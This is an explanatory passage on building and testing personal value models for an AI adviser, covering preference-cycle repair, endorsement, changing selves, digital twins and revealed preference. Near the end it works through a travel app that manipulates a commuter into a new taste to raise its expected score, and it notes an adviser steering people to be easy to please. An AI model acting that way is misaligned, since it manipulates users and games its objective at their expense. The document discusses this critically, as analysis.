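Rankings are also not enough when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the commuter has to choose between the bicycle and the train the evening before, without knowing whether it will snow. The CP-net shows that the bicycle is better if it stays dry and the train is better if it snows, but not how likely snow must be to justify taking the train.

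In the weighted model, the bicycle scores 0.184 higher than the train on a dry day and 0.192 lower in snow. If those scores can serve as utilities, the train is the better choice when the chance of snow is above about 49%. If the loss in snow were ten times the gain on a dry day, the threshold would be 9%, although the ranking in each kind of weather would be the same.

A sensible compromise is to store rankings and ask for a number only when a real choice depends on one. If the choice is between cycling and taking the train, the system could ask how many dry mornings of cycling rather than taking the train would make up for one morning of cycling in snow. If the answer is ten, the system should recommend the train whenever the chance of snow is above about 9%.

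## Repairing contradictions and keeping the model up to date

Suppose the commuter prefers the bicycle to the train, the train to the car, and the car to the bicycle. In a directed preference graph, where each arrow runs from the preferred option to the other one, these answers form a loop:

bicycle → train → car → bicycle

A system that compares two options at a time could then recommend any of the three. It ends with the car if it compares the bicycle with the train first, and with the bicycle if it compares the train with the car first. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a similar example in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), where the dessert someone ends up with depends on the order of the offers. They swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie, and stop when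 they notice that the swaps go in a circle.

### Changing as few arrows as possible

niplav, who writes under that name on LessWrong, repairs a graph by looking for the consistent ranking closest to it. The distance is the number of arrows that someone would have to add or remove, so reversing an arrow counts as two changes. Three options have six possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Answers it overturns | Changes |
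|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, train, car | Car over bicycle | 2 |
| Train, car, bicycle | Bicycle over train | 2 |
| Car, bicycle, train | Train over car | 2 |
| Any of the other three | Two answers | 4 |

The method rules out half the rankings but can't choose among the rest. niplav (2022) calls the number of equally close rankings the graph's "confusion", which is 3 here. It would also be 3 if the commuter had said only that they prefer the bicycle to the train, because the car could then go first, last or in the middle. Since the number doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a missing answer, the system has to check the graph itself to decide whether to ask the commuter to reconsider or to ask about the car. Ties are common, as only about 16% of all possible graphs with four options have a single closest ranking.

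The closest ranking can also overturn the answer the person is surest of. Suppose the commuter prefers the bicycle to both the train and the bus, prefers each of those to the car, and prefers the car to the bicycle. Keeping the last answer would mean reversing at least two others, so every closest ranking drops the last answer. But the commuter may prefer the car to the bicycle because of a bad knee, and be surer of that answer than of the others. niplav uses a graph of this shape to show that the method can discard a preference that was consistent on its own.

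The method preserves a clear preference for one group of options over another. If the commuter prefers all three vehicles to walking and to hitchhiking, niplav's proof guarantees that every closest ranking will put the vehicles above both, even if the preferences among the vehicles contradict each other. Finding the closest ranking is NP-hard, but eight options have only 40,320 rankings to check.

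### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Hodge decomposition also uses the strength of each preference. It splits the answers into a part that a single set of scores can explain and a part that consists of cycles. Jiang and colleagues developed the version called HodgeRank to combine ratings from many people, and niplav applies it to the preferences of one agent.

Suppose the commuter says that having the bicycle instead of the train is worth €6 a week, the train instead of the car €5, and the car instead of the bicycle €1. The method looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to these numbers, by minimising

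Σ over pairs of (stated difference − difference in scores)²

With three options and an answer for every pair, there is a shortcut. Going round the loop, the differences add up to 6 + 5 + 1 = 12. Consistent differences would add up to zero, so each answer contains 12 ÷ 3 = 4 of pure cycle:

| Comparison | Stated | Consistent part | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle over train | 6 | 2 | 4 |
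| Train over car | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Car over bicycle | 1 | −3 | 4 |

If the car scores 0, the train scores 1 and the bicycle 3. Taking the strength of each answer into account breaks the three-way tie by reversing the weakest answer.

The remainder shows how far to trust this ranking. One way to measure its size is to sum the squares of the numbers in each column, which gives 62 for the stated differences, 14 for the consistent part and 48 for the remainder. The cycle accounts for 77% of the total. If the commuter had instead said that the bicycle was worth €8 more than the car, the ranking would be the same, but the remainder would be only €1 per comparison, or about 2% of the total. A remainder that small could easily come from random inconsistency in the answers, so the system can ignore it.

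A large remainder suggests that the commuter judged each pair by a different standard. They may have compared the bicycle with the train on exercise, the train with the car on cost, and the car with the bicycle on weather. The system should ask what they had in mind, and may find a missing value or contextual condition. The remainder doesn't identify the faulty answer, because the calculation spreads the inconsistency evenly over all three comparisons. With more options, HodgeRank also separates cycles among three options from longer loops, which helps narrow the search for the inconsistency.

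When all three preferences in a cycle are equally strong, HodgeRank gives every option a score of 0, as niplav shows with an example in which each difference is 1. This seems better than choosing one of three strict rankings at random, because it makes clear that the answers contain no ranking. HodgeRank is also fast, with a running time that grows with the cube of the number of options. In niplav's tests on small graphs, however, changing the fewest arrows preserved more of the parts that were already consistent.

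Neither method is enough for preferences about risk. Someone may prefer one gamble to another but reverse that preference when the probabilities change slightly. A single number on the arrow between two outcomes can't record both judgements. niplav found no satisfactory general way to represent and repair such preferences.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's proposal covers more than cycles. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes while thinking about only a small part of the world. In an example from *Partial preferences and models*, someone deciding whether to walk or run home may think about being tired or being late to meet a friend, while assuming that Sweden's GDP and the number of malaria deaths are in their usual range. Armstrong later replaced that post's formal definition because it couldn't express graded preferences such as "the more people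 smile, the better the world is" (*Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*).

Each partial preference gets a weight for its strength. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* then combines them into one utility function with a least-squares calculation much like HodgeRank's. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a weight of 1. The first two preferences imply a utility gap of 2 between A and C, while the third implies a gap of 1. The calculation gives a gap of 4/3.

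The main difference is that Armstrong uses the weights twice, so a stronger preference also counts for more in the compromise. With the commuter's three answers, the bicycle then leads the train by €4.54 and the train leads the car by €3.24, instead of €2 and €1. The preference for the car over the bicycle hardly counts, because its weight is only 1. Armstrong's reason is that people with only a slight preference generally don't care much about getting the order right. But the commuter could be certain that the difference is worth exactly €1. A system could avoid this problem by storing the strength of a preference separately from the person's confidence in it.

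### Disapproving of one's own desire

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong adds a second number, called endorsement, for how strongly one preference counts for or against having another. Endorsement can represent the driver who wishes they didn't enjoy driving, which the commuter's original weighted sum could not.

Suppose the driver gives the pleasure of driving a weight of 0.7 and exercise a weight of 0.4. The car provides only pleasure and the bicycle only exercise, so the car wins. The driver also has a preference about their own preferences, "I don't want to care about enjoying the drive", with a weight of 0.4 and an endorsement of −1. The simplest way to apply it is

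adjusted weight = own weight + Σ (weight of the other preference × its endorsement), but never below 0

The weight on the pleasure of driving falls to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the bicycle now wins by 0.4 to 0.3. If the disapproval had a weight of 0.9, the weight on pleasure would stop at 0 rather than fall to −0.2, because a negative weight would make the system look for unpleasant drives, which the driver never asked for. Armstrong draws the same distinction between wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat, and not wanting to care about one's body weight.

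A strong preference of this kind can eliminate weaker ones. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and has weak preferences about where objects lie on a conveyor belt. Its preference that only the bins should matter reduces the weights of the conveyor-belt preferences to zero.

Preferences can also endorse or reject one another in a circle. To handle this, Armstrong's earlier post puts all the preferences in a sequence, lets each one adjust only those after it, and averages the results over every possible sequence. In the driver's case, the disapproval comes before the pleasure of driving in half of the sequences. The pleasure's adjusted weight is 0.3 in those and 0.7 in the others, for an average of 0.5, so the method again favours the car. The averaging halves the effect of the disapproval even though the driver's preferences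 contain no circle.

This illustrates the main objection to the proposal, that the result depends on choices the person never made. Nobody asked the driver which of the two procedures to use. A commenter on the post complained that it made many specific choices without explaining them, and Armstrong agreed that not all of them had deep philosophical justifications.

Armstrong replies more fully in the Future of Life Institute interview that every method has to make many such choices, because people also have contradictory views about how to resolve their contradictions. He therefore aims for an adequate result instead of an ideal one, and writes the choices down so others can examine them. A person with strong views about how to combine preferences can override the defaults. He also argues that if a small change in the procedure could lead to disaster, something must be wrong with the whole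 approach.

That is a reasonable standard for avoiding catastrophes, but it doesn't help much with the driver, since neither driving nor cycling is a disaster. A personal system could run both procedures and ask the driver when they disagree. Even then, some people will reject any description of what they want because it came from a machine. Armstrong lists this as a problem he doesn't know how to solve.

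### Measuring conflict between values

Phil Goetz proposed a measure of internal conflict in *Averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*. The post is mainly about combining the values of many people, but the measure applies to one person's network. Each value has a strength from 0 to 1. A link between two values has a number from −1 to 1 for how far they recommend the same behaviour. The formula is

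conflict = −Σ over pairs of (strength of one × strength of the other × link)

For the commuter, the importance weights can serve as strengths and the correlations between the vehicles' impacts as links. Health and money saved correlate at 1, and each correlates with punctuality at −0.98. With the commuter's usual weights, the conflict among these three values is 0.137.

Goetz treats conflict as something to minimise, and several commenters asked why. He answered that he prefers value systems that don't usually contradict themselves. One commenter replied with the example of a shopper who likes both large loaves of bread and cheap ones. These values conflict because large loaves tend to cost more. Should the shopper learn to like small loaves, or expensive ones? Another commenter argued that a rational agent pursues the values it has rather than choosing values because they are easy to satisfy.

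Goetz conceded part of the point. He called the choice of bread an ordinary optimisation problem and said he had been thinking of cases such as someone trying to be both a soldier and a Christian who loves their enemies. He maintained that more conflict is worse, but did not claim that people can or should eliminate it. He distinguished deep values from the surface values that people revise, for example when they become vegetarian or give up smoking.

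The commuter example supports the critics. If the commuter stopped caring about punctuality, the conflict would fall from 0.137 to −0.051, but a system that made this change would discard the commuter's most important value. The conflict also depends on the available options. If the new cycle lane raises the bicycle's punctuality from 0.4 to 0.7, the conflict falls to 0.087, even though the commuter's values stay the same. A system can still use the measure to find where a better option would help most, as long as it doesn't treat reducing the conflict as a goal in itself.

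### Preferences that change with experience

Some contradictions disappear if the system records when the person expressed each preference. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the example of someone who prefers oranges to apples only if they have been eating apples all week. If the system stores a preference for apples on Monday and one for oranges on Friday but omits the dates, the graph contains a loop. Adding a condition about recent meals removes the loop. Cranefield and colleagues' care assistant similarly tracks which values it has recently satisfied.

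People can also be wrong about what they will want. The same post describes someone who wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, but will actually want oranges. Asking on a single day can't reveal the mistake, so the post recommends assessing preferences over time.

Larger changes come when a person finds out why they held a value. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to be slim because they think it will make them happier or healthier. If they become slim and nothing else improves, they may stop caring about being slim. His proposal would therefore also use the weight a person is likely to give a value in future, after thinking about it or living with it.

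That weight can depend on how a question first comes up. In another of Armstrong's examples, someone with no opinion about liposuction may turn against it if they first hear of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but approve if they first hear of it as a way for efficient people to optimise. Armstrong would count only futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence from the AI. He considers the exact definition of those futures vital but leaves it open.

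Averaging over possible futures can also produce a weight that the person will never have. If they are equally likely to end up caring a great deal about something or not at all, the average is a moderate weight, and a system that acts on it will have a reason to steer them towards it. It would be safer for the system to store both possibilities and prefer options that the person can reverse later.

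Sometimes the options change meaning. A commuter who has treated "car" and "driving" as the same thing has to separate them when driverless taxis arrive. niplav discusses an approach by Peter de Blanc that matches the states of an old model of the world with those of a new one, according to how actions lead from one state to another. Values attached to the old states can then carry over to their closest counterparts. A driverless taxi would match the commuter's car in arrival time but would also let them read on the way, so the system should transfer the punctuality score and ask about the rest.

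### When a choice changes the chooser

Some choices change the values a person would use to judge them. Suppose someone has a job offer in another city. They now give family a weight of 0.7 and career 0.3, but expect the job to reverse those weights.

| | Family | Career | Score with present weights | Score with later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.65** | 0.45 |
| Take the job | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | **0.72** |

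By their present values they should stay, but if they take the job, they will probably be glad they did. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that both judgements count. He evaluates each possible life by a weighted average of how the person would value it at different times within that life. If they stay, their values don't change, so staying scores 0.65 throughout. The job scores 0.48 by their present values and 0.72 by their later ones. With equal weight on the present and later selves, the job averages 0.60, so they should stay. They should take the job if the later self gets more than about 71% of the weight.

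The calculation assumes that 0.72 means as much for the later self as for the present one. The same problem arises when comparing two people's satisfaction. L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty, that people can't properly imagine some experiences, such as having a first child, in advance. Pettigrew responds by using evidence about how such experiences have affected others. Paul objects that someone who bases a major life decision on statistics about other people is no longer choosing authentically.

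It is also unclear whether a future self deserves a say if the present self finds its values repugnant. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects to become more conservative, so he signs a document giving the land away and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. Averaging his present and future values would give some weight to the older man's wish to keep the land, even though the young man regards that wish as a corruption.

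An AI adviser makes this problem more serious because its advice can influence who the person becomes. If later satisfaction had enough weight, the system could score well by recommending whatever would make the person easiest to please. One safeguard is to ask whether the person would now welcome the change, similar to the moral graph's test of whether moving from one value to another makes someone wiser. Someone could then give little weight to a more ambitious later self they dread becoming and a lot to a more patient one they hope to become.

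### Letting the person correct the model

Most updates are smaller than this, and the person can often state them as exceptions. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, suits such corrections because its rules apply only when nothing known contradicts them. A default has three parts: a condition, an assumption that must be consistent with everything else in the model, and a conclusion. For example:

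If it is a workday, and it is consistent to assume that the commuter wants to cycle, conclude that the commuter wants to cycle.

Suppose the commuter adds, "On Fridays I pick up the children, so I don't want to cycle." The assumption is now inconsistent with the model on Fridays, so the system stops drawing the conclusion for that day but still draws it for the others. If the children later start taking the bus, the commuter can delete the exception, and the system returns to the old conclusion without asking any new questions. If the system had instead lowered the importance of health to avoid choosing the bicycle on Fridays, it would have affected every other choice that involves health.

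Two defaults can also conflict. One might favour the train in cold weather, while another favours the car when the commuter has shopping to carry. On a cold day with shopping, default logic allows two consistent sets of conclusions, one for each vehicle. The system can show both to the commuter, who chooses which rule should take priority, and then store that choice as a rule for cold days with shopping.

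When someone departs from a plan, it is a good time to correct the model, but the system has to find out how much to change. Suppose a commuter who planned to cycle on a Tuesday drives instead. If the cause was a flat tyre, the stored preferences should stay the same. A regular Tuesday delivery would require an exception, and a loss of interest in exercise would require a new importance weight. Asking only "Do you prefer the car?" could lead the system to record a lasting preference because of a flat tyre. It would be better to ask what was different that day and whether it will happen again, and then show the commuter which future recommendations the correction would change.

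## Testing the model against what the person says

Once the commuter's graph is free of contradictions, it should predict answers the commuter hasn't given yet. The test needs new answers because a model with enough adjustable weights can match the old ones by chance.

### A test protocol

Suppose the commuter has answered 100 questions, each a choice between two journeys. The test has five steps:

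1. Before fitting any weights, the system sets aside 40 of the questions at random.
2. It estimates the weights from the other 60.
3. It predicts the 40 answers and counts how many it gets right.
4. It repeats the predictions with three baselines, which are equal weights, the average person's weights, and another person's model.
5. Two weeks later, it asks some of the 40 questions again, in a new order and with the two journeys swapped, to find out how often the commuter repeats an answer.

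The results might look like this:

| Model | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The commuter's own | 30 (75%) |
| Average person's weights | 26 (65%) |
| Equal weights | 25 (62.5%) |
| Another person's model | 23 (57.5%) |

If the estimated weights predict the commuter's choices better than equal weights do, they add something to the list of values, but almost anyone's weights might do that. Most people prefer a cheap, punctual journey to an expensive, late one, so a model of people in general will predict many of the commuter's choices. If the commuter's own model predicts them better than the average person's model does, that is evidence that it has captured something individual. Another person's model is usually easier to beat, because it includes that person's quirks. If that model predicts the commuter's choices as well as the commuter's own does, either the two people hardly differ or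 the questions don't reveal their differences.

Forty questions leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of a score of 75% is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40) = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 62% to 88%. Halving the error would take 160 questions.

The lead over the average person's model is uncertain too, because it depends only on the questions where the two models disagree. If they disagree on ten and the commuter's model is right on seven, a coin toss would do at least as well 17% of the time. A better test would include more questions on which the models disagree. If the commuter's model were right on 28 out of 40, a coin toss would do at least as well less than 1% of the time. The system should still keep the random questions, since they show how accurate the model is on ordinary choices.

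### The accuracy ceiling

Even a perfect model will get some answers wrong if the commuter doesn't always choose the same way. Suppose the commuter picks their favourite of two journeys with probability p, independently each time. They give the same answer twice if they pick the favourite both times or the other journey both times, so

repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

If the commuter repeats 80% of their answers, the probability p that they choose their favourite is 0.887. A model that always names the favourite is therefore right about 89% of the time, which is higher than the repeat rate. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the repeat rate and treat 1 as the maximum, but here the best possible model would score 0.887 ÷ 0.8 = 1.11.

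The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose the commuter always gives the same answer to 60% of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. The repeat rate is still 80%, because half of the coin tosses match, but no model can get more than 80% right. A repeat rate of 80% therefore puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%. Asking each question several times would narrow the range by showing which questions the commuter is unsure about.

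The commuter's two answers may also not be independent. If the commuter remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, the repeat rate will be too high. The protocol includes a delay and shuffles the questions to make this less likely.

### How stable moral preferences are

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers about which of two imaginary patients should get a single donated kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared in every session. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

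In the larger study, three of the six repeated choices were easy. More than 99% of answers to these favoured the same patient, and individuals almost never changed their minds. On the three hard choices, people gave their own more common answer 86–88% of the time. Some always gave the same answer, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on all six choices.

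These percentages are estimates of p, the chance that a person gives their usual answer, not the chance that they repeat an answer. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will repeat an answer only about 76% of the time.

One of the hard choices shows why the average person's model is an important baseline. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Across all participants, 53% of answers favoured the first patient, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone could be right at most 53% of the time. A model that predicted each person's usual answer could be right about 86% of the time. On the easy choices both models would score about 99%, so a test of only easy choices can't detect individual differences.

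People were more likely to change an answer when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that haste wasn't the main cause of the changes. Inconsistency in close choices is a problem for any system that learns from choices, because these choices also provide the most information about the weights.

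Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73% of the time. Models of an artificial decider that followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to a single session. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much people differ, because the researchers used all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, which makes those models less noisy than the single-session ones.

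*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design in a larger study, analysing answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. The error rate of individual models was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and estimated weights were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. An accuracy of 75% may therefore be close to the best possible for one person and poor for another, so each model should be judged against the highest accuracy that the person's own consistency allows.

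The individual models also made fewer errors than one trained on everybody's choices. But the shared model was a version of GPT-2, an old language model, while the individual ones were neural networks built for this kind of data, so the improvement could come from the personal data, the more suitable method, or both. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also reports that individual models did better than group models on two datasets.

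People can change their answers without making a mistake. Over the sessions, the people with the most stable answers came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A system should follow the later answers if the person has worked out what matters, but perhaps not if the person is tired. It can't tell which from the choices alone, so it has to ask.

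### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can predict a choice correctly and still be wrong about why the person made it. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. In one hard choice taken from Boerstler's research, two people chose the same patient, one because that patient had waited longer and the other because the patient had a dependent. A model with a large weight on dependents would predict both choices correctly. If the patient had no dependent, the model could easily mispredict the choice of the person who cared about waiting time.

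People can also have different reasons for caring about the same feature. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because the patient might take worse care of the new kidney, while others thought patients should be held responsible for their past behaviour. A test could separate these reasons by asking about a patient who used to drink heavily but has been sober for ten years. Some interviewees took waiting time as a sign of how urgently a patient needed the kidney, others as a sign of how long the patient had suffered, and others as a sign of who was next in the queue.

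The commuter's model could have the same problem. Suppose the system has swapped the weights on health and money, giving health 0.16 and money 0.32. Its predictions for ordinary journeys would stay the same. But suppose the commuter's bicycle breaks and hiring one costs €8 a day, which lowers the bicycle option's impact on money from 1 to 0. The bicycle should still score higher than the train, 0.60 to 0.576, but with the swapped weights it scores only 0.44 and the train wins. A few invented cases like this can reveal the error.

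The reasons people give aren't fully reliable either. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions as they talked. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. If the model's explanation differs from the commuter's, the system should try another case before it changes a weight.

### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one person so that it can answer questions as that person would. It needs no explicit weights, so it is an obvious alternative to a value graph. How well the twins seem to perform depends heavily on the baseline they are compared with.

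In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, as that person would. The model matched 69% of people's answers, while people repeated 81% of their own answers two weeks later. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85%. But with a repeat rate of 81%, a perfect model could match as many as 90% of a person's answers, so this one may have reached only about three-quarters of what was possible. When the model knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics, it scored 71% on the same adjusted measure, so the interviews did add information about the individual.

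Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of survey questions. The twins scored 71.7% on questions they hadn't seen, while people who answered the same questions again scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. The twins' score is 88% of the people's, but random guessing scored 59.2%, partly because the measure gives credit for near misses. The twins therefore covered only 56% of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency. The study didn't compare the twins with a model of the average person.

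Some of the errors came from the twins being too knowledgeable or too sensible. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number. Another question described a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, added the missing baselines. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to hiring by algorithm, and compared their answers with those of their twins:

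| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The full record hardly improved the twins' accuracy, but it did improve the correlation, which measures how well their predictions reflect differences between people. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are both off by one point each time, but only the second gets the order right. An adviser needs both accuracy and correlation, because knowing that the commuter cares more about punctuality than a neighbour does isn't enough to decide whether the commuter should take the car.

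The twins' answers were closer to those of the model that was given no information about the person than to the person's own. They were also less varied than real people's answers on 154 of the 164 measures. Changing the underlying language model didn't fix the problem. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well, which is encouraging for a compact value model.

A 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper reports more positive results, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and combining the interviews with survey answers. The twins matched 72.8% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. Giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3%, and people matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. The twins also agreed with the person they modelled more often than with a model that had no personal information, whereas Peng and colleagues found the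 opposite.

The newer model and the different questions may each explain part of the difference. The interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng's studies asked about less familiar situations. The revised paper also found no benefit from richer information in five games where people divided or risked real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27–0.29, while predicting the group average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own answers differed by 0.21 when they played again. A personal value model therefore needs testing on new kinds of choice as well as familiar ones. If the commuter's model has learned only from journeys, it should be tested on some job offers before anyone uses it for career advice.

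A model can also be accurate on average but fail for unusual people. Most people are near the middle of a personality scale, so a model that gives everyone a middling score will have a low average error. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) therefore checks predictions separately for people with low and high scores. Many of the models it tested stayed close to typical answers, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. The same check would help with values, since a model that works for most commuters may fail the few who care about emissions above everything else.

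### Asking whether the graph is theirs

A more direct test is to show the commuter the graph and ask whether it describes them. Their answer can reveal something that prediction misses, such as that they enjoy driving but wish they didn't.

People may agree with any plausible description of themselves. Few commuters would reject a graph showing that they care about their health, like to be on time and don't want to waste money. Psychologists call this tendency to accept general descriptions as personal the Barnum effect. The visually impaired travellers in Berka's study sometimes confirmed answers that the system had recorded wrongly. The high approval rate in the values card study would be easier to interpret if we knew how many people would have accepted somebody else's card.

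Keswani and colleagues interviewed people as they chose between patients, and showed them five descriptions of ways to decide, such as following one's gut, using if-then rules, or giving each feature a weight and adding up the results. Many people chose the weights as the best match, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused how they decided with how they thought hospitals should decide. The reasons they gave while choosing between patients were more informative than the descriptions they picked.

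A line-up makes it harder for the commuter to agree with the model out of politeness. The system could show them four unlabelled graphs: their own, the average person's, another person's, and a copy of their own with the two largest weights swapped. It would then ask which one is theirs. Someone guessing would have a 25% chance of being right in one line-up, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right in all of five line-ups, each about a different part of life. If the commuter couldn't tell their own graph from the copy with swapped weights, their approval of it would be weak evidence that those weights are right.

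A line-up can also use the trade-offs that the weights imply, such as the €4 a day the commuter would pay for ten more punctual trips in every 100. Another person's graph might imply €1. The system can show both figures without saying whose they are and ask the commuter which is closer to what they would pay.

The results of the line-up and the prediction test may conflict. If the commuter recognises the graph but it predicts their answers badly, it may describe the person they would like to be. A graph that predicts well but that they reject may have captured a habit they don't approve of. In either case, the system should ask whether they want its advice to follow how they usually choose or how they would like to choose.

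## Testing the model against what the person does

Suppose the commuter says that health matters most, accepts a graph that reflects this, and then drives to work every day for a month. With weights of 0.40 on health and 0.32 on punctuality, the bicycle scores 0.808 and the car 0.32. In the logistic choice model with k = 10, the commuter would choose the car over the bicycle less than 1% of the time. A month of driving is practically impossible under this model, so some part of it must be wrong. The driving alone doesn't show whether the error is in the weight on health, the list of options, or the assumption that people mostly choose what they value.

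### The revealed-preference argument

The commuter gives up some comfort to cycle in the rain but gives up nothing by saying that health matters. This difference is much of the appeal of revealed preference. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three meanings of the term: a research programme that provides tools for deriving a utility function from recorded choices, the claim that economists should consider only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. A system can use the tools without accepting either claim.

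Revealed preference tools require consistent choices. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks the car when the train is available must never pick the train over the car. If choices satisfy a stronger version of this axiom, economists can construct a utility function that reproduces them and use it to predict new choices.

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in this theory, consistency is a property of the choices themselves, whatever the motives behind them. The economist Amartya Sen objected to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket, but would take an apple if there were also an orange. Another visitor stays for tea rather than going home, but goes home if the host also offers cocaine. Both violate the axiom, although neither has changed their mind. Similarly,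 a commuter might leave the last shared car at the office for a colleague, but take one when there are two.

Sen also thought that economists expect too much of a single ranking. People's choices reflect their commitments to other people, traditions and moral ideas as well as their own interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes it doubtful that preferences can be closely tied both to what people choose and to what is good for them. Sen suggested ranking the rankings themselves, as *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) describes. The commuter could prefer a ranking that puts health first to one that puts comfort first, whichever they currently act on.

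Choices can also be misleading when they rest on false beliefs. In an example that Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. A system that recorded a preference for wasabi would probably mispredict Sam's next meal. A defender of revealed preference can respond by describing the options in more detail. Someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next may be choosing "tea before an important meeting", which is a different option from tea on a relaxed day. The commuter's contextual conditions add the same kind of detail. But with enough detail every choice becomes unique, and no behaviour could contradict the model.

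### Why acts and values come apart

Each explanation for the commuter's driving predicts something different about a situation that the system hasn't yet observed:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Health matters less than the commuter says | They also give up health for small gains in other parts of life, such as meals and sleep |
| Habit | They cycle while the car is being repaired, and keep cycling after it comes back |
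| Limited options | They start cycling when their workplace installs a shower |
| False belief | They expect the ride to take 70 minutes, and start cycling when they learn that it takes 45 |
| Weak will | In the evening they plan to cycle, in the morning they drive, and later they regret it |
| Influence of the system | They drive less often when the travel app stops listing the car first |

Some of these observations fit more than one explanation. If the commuter keeps cycling after the car comes back, they may have lost the habit of driving during the repair, or learned that the ride is quicker than they thought. Asking them before the repair how long they think the ride takes would help distinguish these explanations. Habit and weak will can also look the same in a travel log. Asking each evening about the next day's plan would help, because a habitual driver may not have made one.

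The commuter may also be looking after their health in another way. If driving leaves time for a swim before work, the model's assumption that the journey is their only chance to exercise is wrong. Asking a few questions about the rest of their day could explain the mismatch without any change to the weight on health.

### When the system shapes the choices

A system that learns from a person's choices may have influenced those choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then treats their purchases as evidence that they really like the product.

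They also show why a system might manipulate people even if it doubts that the new taste is genuine. Suppose a travel app can satisfy the commuter's values to a level of 0.60 if it leaves their tastes alone. It could instead get them hooked on a game for train journeys, a taste it can satisfy completely. The app gives this taste only a 5% chance of being what the commuter really values. If it isn't, the level for their real values will be 0.59. The expected level is

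0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.61

so the app does better by creating the taste. Judging the result only by the values the commuter had beforehand would remove this incentive. But a system might still take control from someone who makes mistakes, on the grounds that it could serve their values better. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

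Online platforms have a similar problem if they treat engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched, as a measure of what users want. Someone may say they want to be asleep by eleven but still watch videos until one because each new video starts automatically. They may love the videos or find it hard to stop. The platform could turn autoplay off on randomly chosen nights and ask the next morning whether they were happy with how they spent the evening. If they watched less and were happier with those evenings, the extra viewing was poor evidence of what they value. The nights need to be random because people who turn autoplay off themselves may already be trying to cut down.

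### Opposite preferences that predict the same acts

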